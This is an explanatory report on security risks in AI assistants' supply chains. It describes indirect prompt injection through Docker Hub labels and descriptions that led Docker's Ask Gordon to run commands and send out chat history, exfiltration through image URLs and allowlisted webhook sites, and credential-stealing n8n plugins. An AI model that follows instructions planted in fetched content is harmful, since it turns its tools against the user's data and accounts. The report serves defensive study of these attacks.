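# Security risks in AI supply chains: how AI assistants inherit weaknesses from the plugins, files and container images they use

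## How an AI assistant comes to act on other people's text and code

An AI assistant is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, search the web, run commands or send messages. Like most modern software, it depends heavily on things made by other people. Those things, and the channels through which they arrive, make up its software supply chain. An ordinary program's supply chain is mostly code, but an assistant's also includes text such as web pages, emails and descriptions of downloaded programs, because a language model takes its instructions in plain language. Someone who controls any of this code or text may be able to turn the assistant against the person using it.

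The concrete examples of this risk date from 2025 and 2026. Most of the published findings come from companies that sell security products, so it matters whether each attack had real victims or was only demonstrated by a researcher.

### From a question to an action

Suppose a user has downloaded a software project and asks the assistant what its setup file does. The exchange runs like this:

1. The software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one reply. At this point it holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's question.
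2. The model cannot open a file. It generates a tool call, a structured request that names a tool ("read file") and the details (which file).
3. The software reads the file and adds its text to the context.
4. The model processes the whole context again, file included, and generates either an answer or another tool call, perhaps for a command that checks whether some component is present.
5. The software runs the command and adds the output. The loop continues until the model generates a final answer.

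Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in *How tool use works*, its documentation for programmers, that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software carries out every action, usually under the user's own account. Unless restricted, a command can access anything the user can, such as documents, saved passwords and the employer's servers.

The risk arises at step 4. The file's text is in the context while the model generates the next tool call, and nothing in the loop records whether that call came from the user's question or from a sentence in the file. A developer can add a check before the call is executed, usually human confirmation, which requires the assistant to ask the user before taking a given action. But the loop can run without this check. Anthropic notes that when tools run on the provider's servers, one request can trigger several web searches or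 code executions before any response comes back.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The setup file might contain a sentence meant for the assistant rather than a human reader. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term in 2022, distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into saying something its maker forbids (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

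A prompt injection is indirect when it arrives in content that the assistant fetches. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat, which picked up instructions from a web page even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page. They argued that when a model processes text retrieved from outside, it is doing something much like executing a stranger's code. They also linked the attack to the supply chain in that first paper, by identifying public code repositories as a place to plant injections.

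A language model can follow orders it finds in a file because it receives all its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how trusted instructions and untrusted documents end up in the same sequence and pass through the same layers of the network, with no hard barrier between them. Developers mark segments of the sequence with tags that identify their source, such as the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output, and train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's output.

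Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags affect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate this role from the model's internal state. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each tag in turn, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the tags. When they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, the tags made little difference, and the way the text sounded determined the role. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words.

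The same was true of text in a user's style inside a tool's output, the combination that matters most here. In three models the probes still attributed it to the user at 79 to 88%. If the tags had worked, the figure would have been close to zero. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Probes need access to a model's internals, which in practice limits them to openly published models, so the explanation is better established for those than for closed commercial ones.

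How often an instruction injected into a file succeeds as an attack depends heavily on its wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports success rates from 0 to 100% across different wordings, with a mean of 52%. An attacker who tried three wordings of one known trick succeeded about 96% of the time, while 130 attempts built around new tricks all failed. In OpenAI's finished ChatGPT product, none of 48 valid trials succeeded, although the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when the researchers accessed it directly through the API. They could not determine what made the difference. A success rate measured on a model alone therefore does not reliably predict the rate for a product built on it.

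### SQL injection and its cure

Security engineers have met a similar problem before with SQL, the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly programmed website might handle a surname search by pasting whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor can then extend the command by typing a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run the extension too, even if it copies out or deletes every record.

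A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. Whatever the text contains, the database treats it only as a surname to look up, never as part of the command.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and the resemblance leads people to expect a similar cure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, David C, a technical director at the agency, argues that this expectation is dangerous. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate may be able to get a CV approved by hiding a line in it that tells the model to approve it. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, but a language model only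 predicts the next token from the text so far, so the recruiter's system has no safe place to put the CV.

David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that they cannot fix it in a language model and should design as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Willison is just as wary of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because he writes that 95% is a failing grade in web security.

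This is an expert's judgement about today's models, not a proof that no model could work otherwise. Some researchers are trying to build models that separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for this in any of them. Neither better prompts nor further training produced reliable separation without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changed the architecture instead. Inside a model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates those numbers for every token of data, so the same word has a different internal form in a document than in an instruction. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training.

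Rotating the data is probably the closest thing to a parameterised query inside a model, but it offers weaker protection. A parameterised query prevents the database from running a value as a command, whereas a model still has to learn to treat rotated data differently, which improves its score but guarantees nothing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists the separation of instructions and data as an open research problem, and rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that create no hard boundary.

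### What people plug into an assistant

Most of the parts come from registries, which are public stores where anyone can download them. npm holds packages of JavaScript code. Docker Hub holds container images, which bundle a program with its files and settings so that it can run in isolation from the rest of the machine.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI assistants to tools and data. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, which connects many devices with one type of plug. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an assistant through the protocol. Docker's *MCP Gateway* describes these servers as "just programs that need to run somewhere", and many run on the user's own computer. A gateway passes requests between assistants and MCP servers and manages the passwords and keys.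 Docker's gateway also runs each server in its own container, with restricted access to the network and the machine.

The Model Context Protocol cannot enforce user consent, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, which also quotes the specification's warning about "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". A server can attach hints to its tools, for instance that a tool is read-only. Under the specification, client software should distrust these hints unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explain that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

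A plugin is an installable extension of an assistant or platform, and may contain code, instructions or both. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for an assistant to use in doing a task. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, the assistant loads only each skill's name and description at startup and reads the rest when a task matches. This means a line or two of text from the skill's author is in the assistant's context from the start, whatever the user asks about.

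### The text route and the code route

An assistant can inherit weaknesses from plugins, files and container images through either text or code. Text written by someone else can enter the model's context, and the model then acts on it. *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker* (Cohen, 2025) reports an attack in which a description on Docker Hub made Docker's assistant send out a user's chat history. Docker has since fixed the flaw. Code written by someone else can also run on the machine without any decision by the model. Malicious plugins for n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, stole credentials this way.

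An attack by text is less reliable than one by code, because a model may follow a sentence one day and ignore it the next, while code does what its author wrote every time. The two also need different defences. Requiring a person to confirm each tool call before it runs can stop an injected call, but not a program that starts running as soon as the user installs it. A scanner that looks for malicious code will not detect an attack written in ordinary English.

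Many components supply both text that enters the model's context and code that runs. An MCP server is a running program, and its tool descriptions and results also enter the context. A skill may contain instructions and a script, and the instructions may lead the model to request that the script be run. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* summarises a whitepaper by Noma, a security vendor, that compares MCP servers with skills. Defenders can log an MCP tool's inputs and outputs, whereas they can see a skill load but can only guess which later action it caused. Skills are usually files that change only when someone updates them. An MCP server set to use the latest version fetches any new release each time the assistant loads it, so a program that was harmless at review can be replaced without anyone choosing to replace it.

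### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison described three conditions that together put an assistant at risk of data theft through the text it reads: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and the term has since become standard.

An assistant for the secretary of an amateur choir might be able to read the choir's inbox, send email, and look up the membership list, which includes home addresses and telephone numbers. A stranger emails to ask about rehearsal times and adds a paragraph, addressed to the assistant, that requests a copy of the list. When the secretary asks the assistant what came in today, the software fetches the message and adds its text to the model's context. The model may then generate one tool call to open the list and another to email it to the stranger, with each tool working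 as its maker intended.

This theft fails if the assistant loses any one of the three abilities: reading the list, reading the inbox where the stranger's paragraph arrives, or sending data out. Removing the email tool may not be enough to stop data from leaving. Willison points out that a request to a website, an image loaded from one or a link the user clicks can each carry data away inside the web address.

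He also observes that vendors who learn of such an attack usually fix it by blocking the specific route the data took out. That works while one company controls the whole product, but it fails when the secretary adds a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for the list from one maker and another for email from a different maker, though neither is dangerous alone. The MCP maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the session and not of any single server. Sometimes one server is enough. In Noma's analysis of hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills, as reported by Help Net Security, half of the servers that could communicate externally also had the other two abilities in the same set of tools. Noma is a vendor, and it counted what could go wrong, not how often data was stolen.

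The test covers only data theft. Sabotage requires less. If the choir's assistant can cancel hall bookings, that tool and a stranger's email are enough. The test also doesn't cover attacks through code. A malicious plugin running under the secretary's account can open the membership list and send it off without involving a model.

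## Docker's Ask Gordon: instructions hidden in container image metadata

Docker makes software for building and running container images. Its AI assistant, Ask Gordon, is built into Docker Desktop and the Docker command-line interface (CLI). A developer can ask it why a container keeps crashing or what an unfamiliar image does. In 2025 two security companies, Noma and Pillar Security, each found that an attacker could take over the assistant through text it fetched to answer such a question. Noma hid the text in an image's label, and Pillar hid it in a description on Docker Hub. Docker fixed both flaws in the same release.

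### What the assistant could read and do

Ask Gordon was in beta (public testing) at the time, but Docker was still adding to its abilities. According to Docker's release notes, it became more widely available in January 2025. In March it gained more information about users' images, containers and volumes (the storage that containers keep between runs), and it could take more actions on users' behalf. A mid-year release gave it access to more than 100 MCP servers.

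The assistant could read private material, including the settings of the user's containers, the logs of past builds and the conversation so far. A build turns source files into an image, and its log records each step. The assistant also read text written by strangers, because anyone who publishes an image on Docker Hub chooses its labels and writes its description.

Cohen, who investigated the assistant for Pillar, names three of its tools. The fetch tool requested web pages, list_builds listed the user's builds, and build_logs retrieved their logs. The assistant could call other tools through Docker's MCP gateway. In both findings, the tools ran without the user's confirmation.

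### DockerDash: from a label to a command

Noma published its finding in February 2026 under the name DockerDash. A label normally holds a fact such as a version number or the maintainer's name, and nothing happens when a program reads it. The Hacker News, which received Noma's report, describes how a label could nevertheless cause a command to run:

1. The attacker writes an instruction into a label and publishes the image.
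2. A user asks Ask Gordon about the image. The assistant reads the image's metadata, including every label, and the text enters the model's context.
3. The model does not separate the instruction from the ordinary descriptions around it, and the assistant sends a matching request to the MCP gateway.
4. The gateway treats this as a normal request from a trusted source and calls the tool without any further check.
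5. The tool runs the command with the user's Docker privileges.

Asking Gordon what an image contained was enough to set off the attack, even if the user never ran the image. Asking this before running an image is a sensible precaution.

"Meta-context injection" is Noma's name for indirect prompt injection through a metadata field. Greshake and colleagues used a web page for the same kind of attack on Bing in 2023. The new part is the route from the text to the command, which passed through several programs with no check at any of them.

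SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft* reports Noma's explanation of the flaw. The assistant treated all image metadata as safe and any commands inside it as legitimate tasks. The gateway then treated every request from the assistant as authorised by the user. The tools could also see a large part of the user's system, so a single bad request could do a lot of damage.

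Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, places much of the blame on the gateway, which he says cannot tell a descriptive label from an instruction that someone has already authorised. That is true, but the gateway had little basis for telling them apart, because a tool call does not include a record of what prompted it. The gateway could still have refused certain calls or asked the user to confirm them.

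### Why the result depended on the version

In the CLI and cloud versions, DockerDash gave the attacker remote code execution. According to BeyondMachines' *Docker Patches Critical 'DockerDash' Flaw in Ask Gordon AI Assistant*, the attacker could stop containers, change their configuration and run commands in the operating system. In Docker Desktop, the assistant had read-only permissions, so the same label could make it collect information but not run commands.

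The model had the same weakness in both cases, but the damage an attacker could do depended on which tools the model could call. This fits David C's advice to design a system as if the attacker could call every tool directly.

Accounts differ slightly on which privileges the attacker gained in the CLI version. The Hacker News writes that the command ran with the victim's Docker privileges, while BeyondMachines refers to the victim's system privileges. The difference may be small in practice, because someone who can start containers can often mount the host machine's folders in them and change the files there.

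### What read-only access still exposed

An attacker who could only read still had plenty to take from Docker Desktop. The Hacker News, BeyondMachines and Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* between them list:

- environment variables and secrets. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them for passwords and access keys;
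- details of running containers, stored images and Docker's own configuration;
- mounted directories, which are folders on the user's machine that a container can open;
- network settings and the layout of the network;
- the MCP tools and other tools on the machine.

An attacker can use a stolen access key to get into another system immediately. Most of the other items would help an attacker plan a second attack by showing which programs the victim runs and how they connect.

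The attack also had to send the data off the machine, and read-only permissions did not prevent this. They stop an assistant from changing things, but a request to a website changes nothing on the user's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attacker could tell the assistant to put the collected data in an outgoing request, which would get past controls designed to stop commands.

In one method, the model writes the stolen data into an image's web address, and the chat window sends the data out when it tries to display the image. This trick was well known by then. Willison calls it "an old classic" in a post about Google's coding tool Antigravity, where another researcher had reported the same problem.

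### How strong the evidence for DockerDash is

The Hacker News, Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek all rely on Noma's account, and none reports a real victim. The Hacker News presents the attack as a hypothetical scenario. None of the three mentions how many times Noma tried the attack or how often the model followed the label's instructions, which matters because success rates for injected text vary widely with the wording. Docker did confirm that the flaw existed, and it changed the product.

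Levi claims more broadly in Cloud Native Now's *Noma Security Identifies Security Flaw in Docker AI Assistant* that an attacker could manipulate almost any AI tool in a similar way if a development team uses it without controls. DockerDash concerns only one product, so it cannot establish that claim, and Noma sells a platform for securing such tools.

### Pillar's finding: a description on Docker Hub

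Cohen's demonstration began with a user's request to describe a Docker Hub repository, the page where a publisher keeps an image's versions and description. In this repository, Cohen had put a short instruction to fetch details from a web address.

The assistant fetched the description and followed the line to the outside page, which held longer instructions. These told it to call its internal tools, combine the results with the chat history, and request a URL on the attacker's server that contained all of this data. The assistant called list_builds and build_logs and sent everything within seconds. The user saw no warning and was not asked for approval.

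Cohen recorded the outgoing request, which is direct evidence that the attack worked at least once. The data included the full chat log and details such as build identifiers and statuses. The build details are fairly harmless on their own, but the chat log could be more harmful because developers asking for help with a fault may paste in error messages, internal addresses or even passwords.

Splitting the instructions between two places also helped conceal them. Anyone checking the description on Docker Hub would have found one short line that looked like a pointer to documentation. The attacker could rewrite the outside page at any time without changing anything on Docker Hub.

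Cohen explains the success of the wording with Pillar's own framework, which considers three properties of an injected instruction:

- **Context** is whether the instruction fits the task. The user had asked about the repository, so the assistant was already gathering information about it.
- **Format** is whether the text resembles what the assistant expects to find. The line looked like ordinary metadata.
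- **Salience** is whether the model is likely to notice the instruction and give it weight. "Fetch details" matched something the assistant did routinely.

This plausibly explains why the model followed that line. Cohen goes further and writes that the case gives the framework "real-world validation", but one successful attack by the company that devised the framework is weak support for that claim. A proper test would use the framework to predict which of several wordings would fail before trying them.

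### The lethal trifecta in Ask Gordon

Cohen applies Willison's three conditions to the assistant, and all of them held:

| Condition | How Ask Gordon met it |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | It could read the chat history, build records and logs |
| Exposure to untrusted content | It read Docker Hub descriptions and any web page they pointed to |
| A way to send data out | Its fetch tool could request any address, with data inside the address |

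The attack used the fetch tool both to retrieve the attacker's full instructions and, later, to send the data out. A developer might give an assistant such a tool to look things up, and might not think of it as a way to send data.

Cohen argues that the attack would have succeeded even with an allowlist of domains, which lets software contact only approved websites, because the malicious line was on Docker Hub itself. Any usable allowlist for a Docker assistant would have to include Docker Hub, where strangers write the descriptions, and an allowlist checks where text comes from without checking its content.

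The argument holds for that first line but not for the whole attack as Cohen carried it out. The assistant contacted outside addresses twice, first to collect the longer instructions and then to deliver the data. A strict allowlist would have blocked both requests. The attacker would then have had to fit all the instructions into the description and find an approved website that could pass the data on.

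Allowlists sometimes include such websites. Willison describes a case in which Antigravity's browser tool could visit only approved domains by default, but the list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. An attacker could send stolen data to that approved domain and collect it there. An allowlist would have made Pillar's attack harder, but how much harder would have depended on every domain it included.

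### From report to fix

Infosecurity Magazine gives the dates for Noma's report, and Cohen gives those for Pillar's publication and the release that fixed the flaw.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | Noma reports DockerDash to Docker |
| 13 October 2025 | Docker confirms the flaw |
| 6 November 2025 | Docker releases Docker Desktop 4.50.0, which fixes both flaws |
| 18 December 2025 | Pillar publishes its finding |
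| February 2026 | Noma publishes DockerDash |

Docker released the update 50 days after Noma's report. Users then had six weeks to install it before Pillar published the first description of an attack, and about three months before Noma published the second.

With the release, Ask Gordon stopped displaying images from URLs that a user provides, which closed the route through image URLs. It also began asking for confirmation before running any MCP tool, whether built in or added by the user.

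The first change blocks only the particular route that a researcher used, a vendor habit that Willison criticises. It would not have stopped Pillar's attack, which sent the data out through the fetch tool. The second change covers both findings because, although a label or description could still cause the model to request a tool, the tool would not run until the user agreed.

Cohen somewhat overstates the effect of this single control in writing that it "breaks the lethal trifecta". After the update, the assistant could still read private data, take in text written by strangers and contact outside servers, and the protection depended on a person noticing that a request was wrong. Cohen's post also suggests measures that would have acted earlier, such as refusing to follow web addresses found in metadata, or showing metadata to the user without letting it trigger actions.

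*DockerDash* (Levi and Blueinfy, 2026) recommends a different remedy, "zero-trust validation", in which software would check all text the model receives, whatever its source. A field that should hold a version number is easy to check, but a free-text description is much harder, because a request to fetch details from a web page may be an attack in one repository and useful advice in another. Docker's two changes did not attempt to judge the text.

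### Severity scores and the missing CVE number

The published severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 on which 7 or more is high and 9 or more is critical. Pillar scored its own finding at about 8.6. BeyondMachines gives that finding 8.8 and DockerDash 9.8, without saying who assigned either score. The Hacker News gives no score for DockerDash, but describes the impact as critical in the CLI and cloud versions and high in Docker Desktop. The 9.8 score therefore reflects the worst case and overstates the danger to people who used only Docker Desktop.

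Neither flaw received a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws. Cohen says that in Pillar's case this was because Ask Gordon was still in beta. That is probably also why DockerDash has no number, though BeyondMachines reports only that it has none.

The missing CVE numbers made the fix easy to overlook. A company that uses the CVE catalogue to decide which updates are urgent would have found no reason there to install 4.50.0 quickly. Docker's release notes listed both changes under bug fixes and enhancements and did not mention an attack. Its page of security announcements skips from version 4.49.0 to 4.54.0.

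The announcement for Docker Desktop 4.54.0 concerns expired access tokens that the program had written into diagnostic files. That flaw received a CVE number, and CVELogic, a site that lists CVE entries, shows a score of 2.4 for it. This minor leak in a finished feature received a public security notice, but the route to remote code execution in Ask Gordon, a beta feature, did not. The beta label describes how complete a product is, and users with the assistant installed were exposed regardless of the label.

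### A label flaw that needed no model

Another flaw in Docker's software, from June 2026, also involved an image label but no language model. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how an attacker could run code as root, the account with full control, on the machine of a user who pointed Docker's MCP software at a malicious image.

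Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50746 · Go · Github.Com/Docker/Mcp-Gateway* (2026) attributes the flaw to how the MCP gateway handled the label describing the server inside an image. The gateway copied the label's contents into a record that also held the settings for starting the server's container, and it used those settings without checking where they came from. An attacker could therefore put settings in the label that gave the container access to every file on the machine.

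This flaw, CVE-2026-55887, has a score of 8.7 and a more complete fix than DockerDash. The gateway now takes only the descriptive fields from the label, so it ignores any start-up settings an attacker puts there. The fix is similar to using a parameterised query in SQL. Ask Gordon has no equivalent fix, because its model has to process the label's text to describe the image.

### How the assistant handles permissions now

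Docker has since made the assistant, now usually called Gordon, more powerful. According to Docker's *Gordon's capabilities*, which covers version 4.74.0 and later, it can run commands, read and write files and fetch web pages. Its commands run with the user's permissions, but it cannot act as an administrator unless the user has granted that. The read-only limit that protected Docker Desktop users from the worst effects of DockerDash no longer applies, so security depends more on the approval step.

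According to Docker's *Gordon's permission model*, the assistant must by default ask before it runs a command, changes a file or fetches anything from the internet. It can read files and list folders without asking, even outside the user's working folder. This rule appears narrower than the one in 4.50.0, which required confirmation for every MCP tool. Docker's *Meet Gordon* nevertheless tells users that "Every action requires your explicit go-ahead."

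Users can also approve a tool for the rest of a session. In Docker's own example, a user asks the assistant to check some containers and clean up the stopped ones. The assistant proposes a command that only lists containers, and the user approves commands for the session. The assistant then deletes the stopped containers without asking again. The user had asked for the clean-up, but the approval would also have covered other commands.

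Session approval could bring back the conditions for data theft. A developer might approve web access for the session so that the assistant can look up an error message, then later ask about an unfamiliar image. If a label in that image causes the model to read a private file and request a web address containing its contents, neither step requires a new approval. This scenario follows from Docker's documented rules but is not a reported attack, and the current model might not follow the label's instructions.

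A setting called YOLO mode turns off approval requests. Docker's *Configure Gordon's tools* explains that users can also restrict the assistant by switching off individual tools, which it then cannot use even with approval, or by blocking particular commands. Administrators of business accounts can enforce these settings across an organisation, and the assistant stays off in such accounts until an administrator enables it. Someone who uses the assistant only to explain images could switch off web access and commands and lose very little.

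Everyone else relies heavily on the window where they approve commands. In version 4.92.0, released on 21 September 2026, Docker fixed a bug that left the command blank in that window.

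## n8n: plugins that stole credentials, and flaws in the platform itself

The attacks on Ask Gordon depended on a model following a stranger's instructions, but attackers could exploit two problems with the automation platform n8n without prompt injection. In the winter of 2025–26, attackers published plugins that sent users' credentials to a server they controlled, and researchers found flaws in n8n's own code that could let an outsider take over the platform. An assistant built on n8n inherits the weaknesses of the software it runs on, even if its model ignores every injected instruction.

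### What n8n does and why it holds so many keys

Companies use n8n to connect services they already have. A user draws a workflow as a chain of steps, called nodes. One node might receive a job application through a web form, a second might save the CV to Google Drive, and a third might notify the hiring manager. *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) reports that n8n's Docker image has been downloaded more than 100 million times and that thousands of companies use n8n.

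An assistant is another node in the workflow. n8n's AI Agent node connects a language model to a set of tools, and n8n's *Tools Agent* explains that the agent picks a tool according to the task. Ordinary nodes can serve as these tools, so a sales team's assistant could look up a customer in Salesforce and save a summary to Google Drive with the same nodes any other workflow would use.

Each of these nodes needs a credential for its service, such as an API key, which is a password for programs, or an OAuth token, which lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. n8n stores all these credentials in one place, so anyone who takes over the server may get into every service it connects to. Attias lists Google Drive, OpenAI, Salesforce, payment processors, customer databases and the systems that build and release a company's software among these services.

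Users can add services that n8n doesn't support by installing community nodes, which are plugins that third parties publish on npm. An assistant can use these as tools too. In *Custom AI Tool*, a thread on n8n's forum, tempire says that in a version from February 2025, the node's developer must declare that it can serve as a tool, and the server's administrator must turn on a setting that allows this.

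### A fake Google Ads node

In January 2026, Raj and Plate (2026), in *n8mare on auth street*, described a community node that posed as a connection to Google Ads. They work for Endor Labs, which sells supply chain security software. The package's name on npm, `n8n-nodes-hfgjf-irtuinvcm-lasdqewriit`, looked like random typing, but inside n8n the node appeared simply as "Google Ads". The attack ran as follows:

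1. The attacker uploads the package to npm, which does not review packages before listing them.
2. A user installs it as a community node. n8n reads the package's description file and adds the node to the workflow editor, where it looks just like an official one.
3. The user adds the node to a workflow, and n8n displays a credential form that the package's author designed. It asks for real Google Ads credentials and an additional "License Key".
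4. The user saves the form. n8n encrypts the entries with AES-256, a strong standard cipher, and stores them in its database.
5. The user runs the workflow. The node's code requests the credentials through a standard n8n function, and n8n decrypts them with its master key and returns them as readable text.
6. The node sends the credentials to the attacker's server, along with the machine's name and network hardware address.

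The attacker disguised the last step as a licence check. The function that sent the data and the web address that received it both had names suggesting licence validation, which would also have explained the extra field in the form. An administrator who noticed the outgoing request might have mistaken it for a routine check by a paid plugin.

The stolen data included a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire, so the attacker could keep using the victim's advertising account until someone revoked the refresh token.

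There is good evidence of how the node worked. The attacker had scrambled its code but also published source maps, files that link compressed code to the original. Raj and Plate used them to reconstruct the source and found the code that stole the credentials.

### Why encrypted storage did not protect the credentials

Encryption at rest protects stored credentials from someone who copies the database without the key. The fake node did not have to break the encryption, because n8n decrypted the credentials for it. A genuine Google Ads node needs a working token to contact Google, so n8n gives each node the credentials that the user has assigned to it. Nothing then restricts where the node sends them.

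n8n does not isolate community nodes from the rest of the platform either. Unlike the MCP servers behind Docker's gateway, they run with the same access as n8n itself. Raj and Plate note that they can read files and environment variables and contact any server on the internet.

This lets a malicious node look for keys outside the credential store. The npm page for *n8n-nodes-mcp*, a community node that connects n8n's assistants to MCP servers, includes a sample setup that puts keys for OpenAI, two search services and a weather service into n8n's environment variables. Any other community node on a server set up this way could read those keys.

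Raj and Plate write that one compromised node gave attackers a "gateway into victims' entire connected digital ecosystems". The lack of isolation makes that possible, but the claim goes further than what they found in the code. The stolen record they show contains only what the user had typed into the node's own form, and they do not report that the node took credentials for any other service.

If an assistant had used this node as a tool, asking the user to confirm the call would not have prevented the theft, because the same call would have fetched the advertising figures and stolen the credentials. Raj and Plate do not say whether the fake node declared itself usable as a tool, but it could steal credentials from any workflow that included it, with or without an assistant.

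### Nine packages and an unknown number of victims

The Hacker News first reported eight malicious packages, while the table that Raj and Plate updated on 13 January lists nine. The ninth is `n8n-nodes-gg-udhasudsh-hgjkhg-official`, one of four packages whose status The Hacker News had listed as uncertain. Endor Labs then confirmed that it was malicious and judged the other three benign.

| Package | Versions counted by Raj and Plate | Weekly downloads, Raj and Plate | Downloads, The Hacker News |
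|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `n8n-nodes-hfgjf-irtuinvcm-lasdqewriit` | 14 | 3,498 | 4,241 |
| `n8n-nodes-gg-udhasudsh-hgjkhg-official` | 26 | 3,150 | 2,863 |
| `n8n-nodes-ggdv-hdfvcnnje-uyrokvbkl` | 16 | 1,557 | 1,657 |
| `n8n-nodes-vbmkajdsa-uehfitvv-ueqjhhhksdlkkmz` | 5 | 450 | 1,493 |
| `n8n-nodes-performance-metrics` | 5 | 96 | 752 |
| `n8n-nodes-gasdhgfuy-rejerw-ytjsadx` | 77 | 80 | 8,385 |
| `n8n-nodes-danev` | 17 | Unknown | 5,525 |
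| `n8n-nodes-rooyai-model` | 10 | Unknown | 1,731 |
| `n8n-nodes-zalo-vietts` | Not given | Unknown | 4,241 |

The last column adds up to almost 31,000 downloads, but this total is a poor measure of how many people lost credentials, because npm also counts downloads by mirror sites and security scanners that fetch new releases automatically. A person who installed one of the packages would have lost nothing until they filled in the form and ran the workflow.

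The figures suggest that automated systems made many of the downloads. Three of the packages have totals ranging from 1,657 to 8,385, yet each averages between 104 and 110 downloads per version. Systems that fetch every release would produce roughly this pattern, while downloads by people would be unlikely to track the number of releases so closely. The calculation is rough because the version counts and the totals come from different sources. The figure 4,241 also appears for two packages, which may be a copying error.

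Neither Raj and Plate nor The Hacker News identifies a victim or explains how anyone would have found a package with such an odd name and chosen to install it. The packages were real malware on a public registry, so this was more than a researcher's demonstration, but how much they stole is unknown.

Raj and Plate examined only the Google Ads node in detail. Sonatype (2026), another security company, also lists the packages as credential stealers. It lists dozens of versions of `n8n-nodes-danev`, well above the 17 in the table. However, Sonatype refers to The Hacker News's article, so it may not have investigated the packages independently.

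Automated scanning was a poor guide to the disputed packages. According to The Hacker News, a ReversingLabs tool found no security issues in the package that Endor Labs later confirmed as malicious. The same tool flagged `n8n-nodes-zl-vietts` for containing a component with a history of malware, but Endor Labs judged that package benign.

### What users can switch off

n8n does not hide the risk. In its documentation, n8n's *Risks* warns that community nodes have full access to the machine and "can do anything, including malicious actions". The fake Google Ads node therefore did not exploit a bug in n8n. It used access that n8n gives to every community node.

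Administrators who run n8n on their own servers can disable all community nodes by setting `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_ENABLED` to false. They can also block only unverified nodes. n8n lists separate settings for installing unverified nodes from npm and for showing verified ones in the editor, where they appear by default.

Workflow Fixes' *N8N Community Nodes Security Risks*, an independent guide, explains that n8n inspects some community nodes and offers them as verified. A server that accepted only verified nodes would presumably have refused the fake Google Ads node. How reliable verification is depends on what n8n checks and whether it repeats the check for each new version. Verified nodes still run without isolation, so an unsafe node that passed inspection by mistake would expose as much as an unverified one.

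The installer for community nodes also had a flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21893* (2026) describes how an administrator could use the flaw to run commands on the server, and reports no evidence of exploitation. The flaw added little to what an attacker could do, because anyone with administrator rights could already install a community node containing any code.

### Ni8mare: a web form that exposed the server's files

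The flaw that received the most attention, CVE-2026-21858, was in n8n's own code. Attias, who works for the data security company Cyera, discovered it and named it Ni8mare. It received the maximum CVSS score of 10 because someone with no account on an n8n server could use it to read the server's files and, in some setups, take control of the server.

The cause was a missing check in n8n's web forms. When a browser sends data to a server, it includes a content type, a short label for the data's format. n8n used one routine for file uploads and another for everything else. The upload routine saved each file in a random temporary location and recorded that location, so a visitor could not choose it. Other parts of n8n checked the content type before handling a file, but the form node did not.

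An attacker could declare a different content type and supply a false record of an uploaded file that pointed to a location of their choice on n8n's own disk. n8n then copied the file at that location and passed it to the next step of the workflow as if the attacker had uploaded it.

The attacker still had to get the file back out. Attias demonstrated this on a kind of workflow many companies might build, in which employees upload documents through a form and ask an assistant questions about them. Attias used the flaw to add n8n's own files to the uploaded documents, then asked the assistant for their contents. The assistant answered as it would a question about any other document. The attack used no injected instructions, so a model better at resisting them would not have helped.

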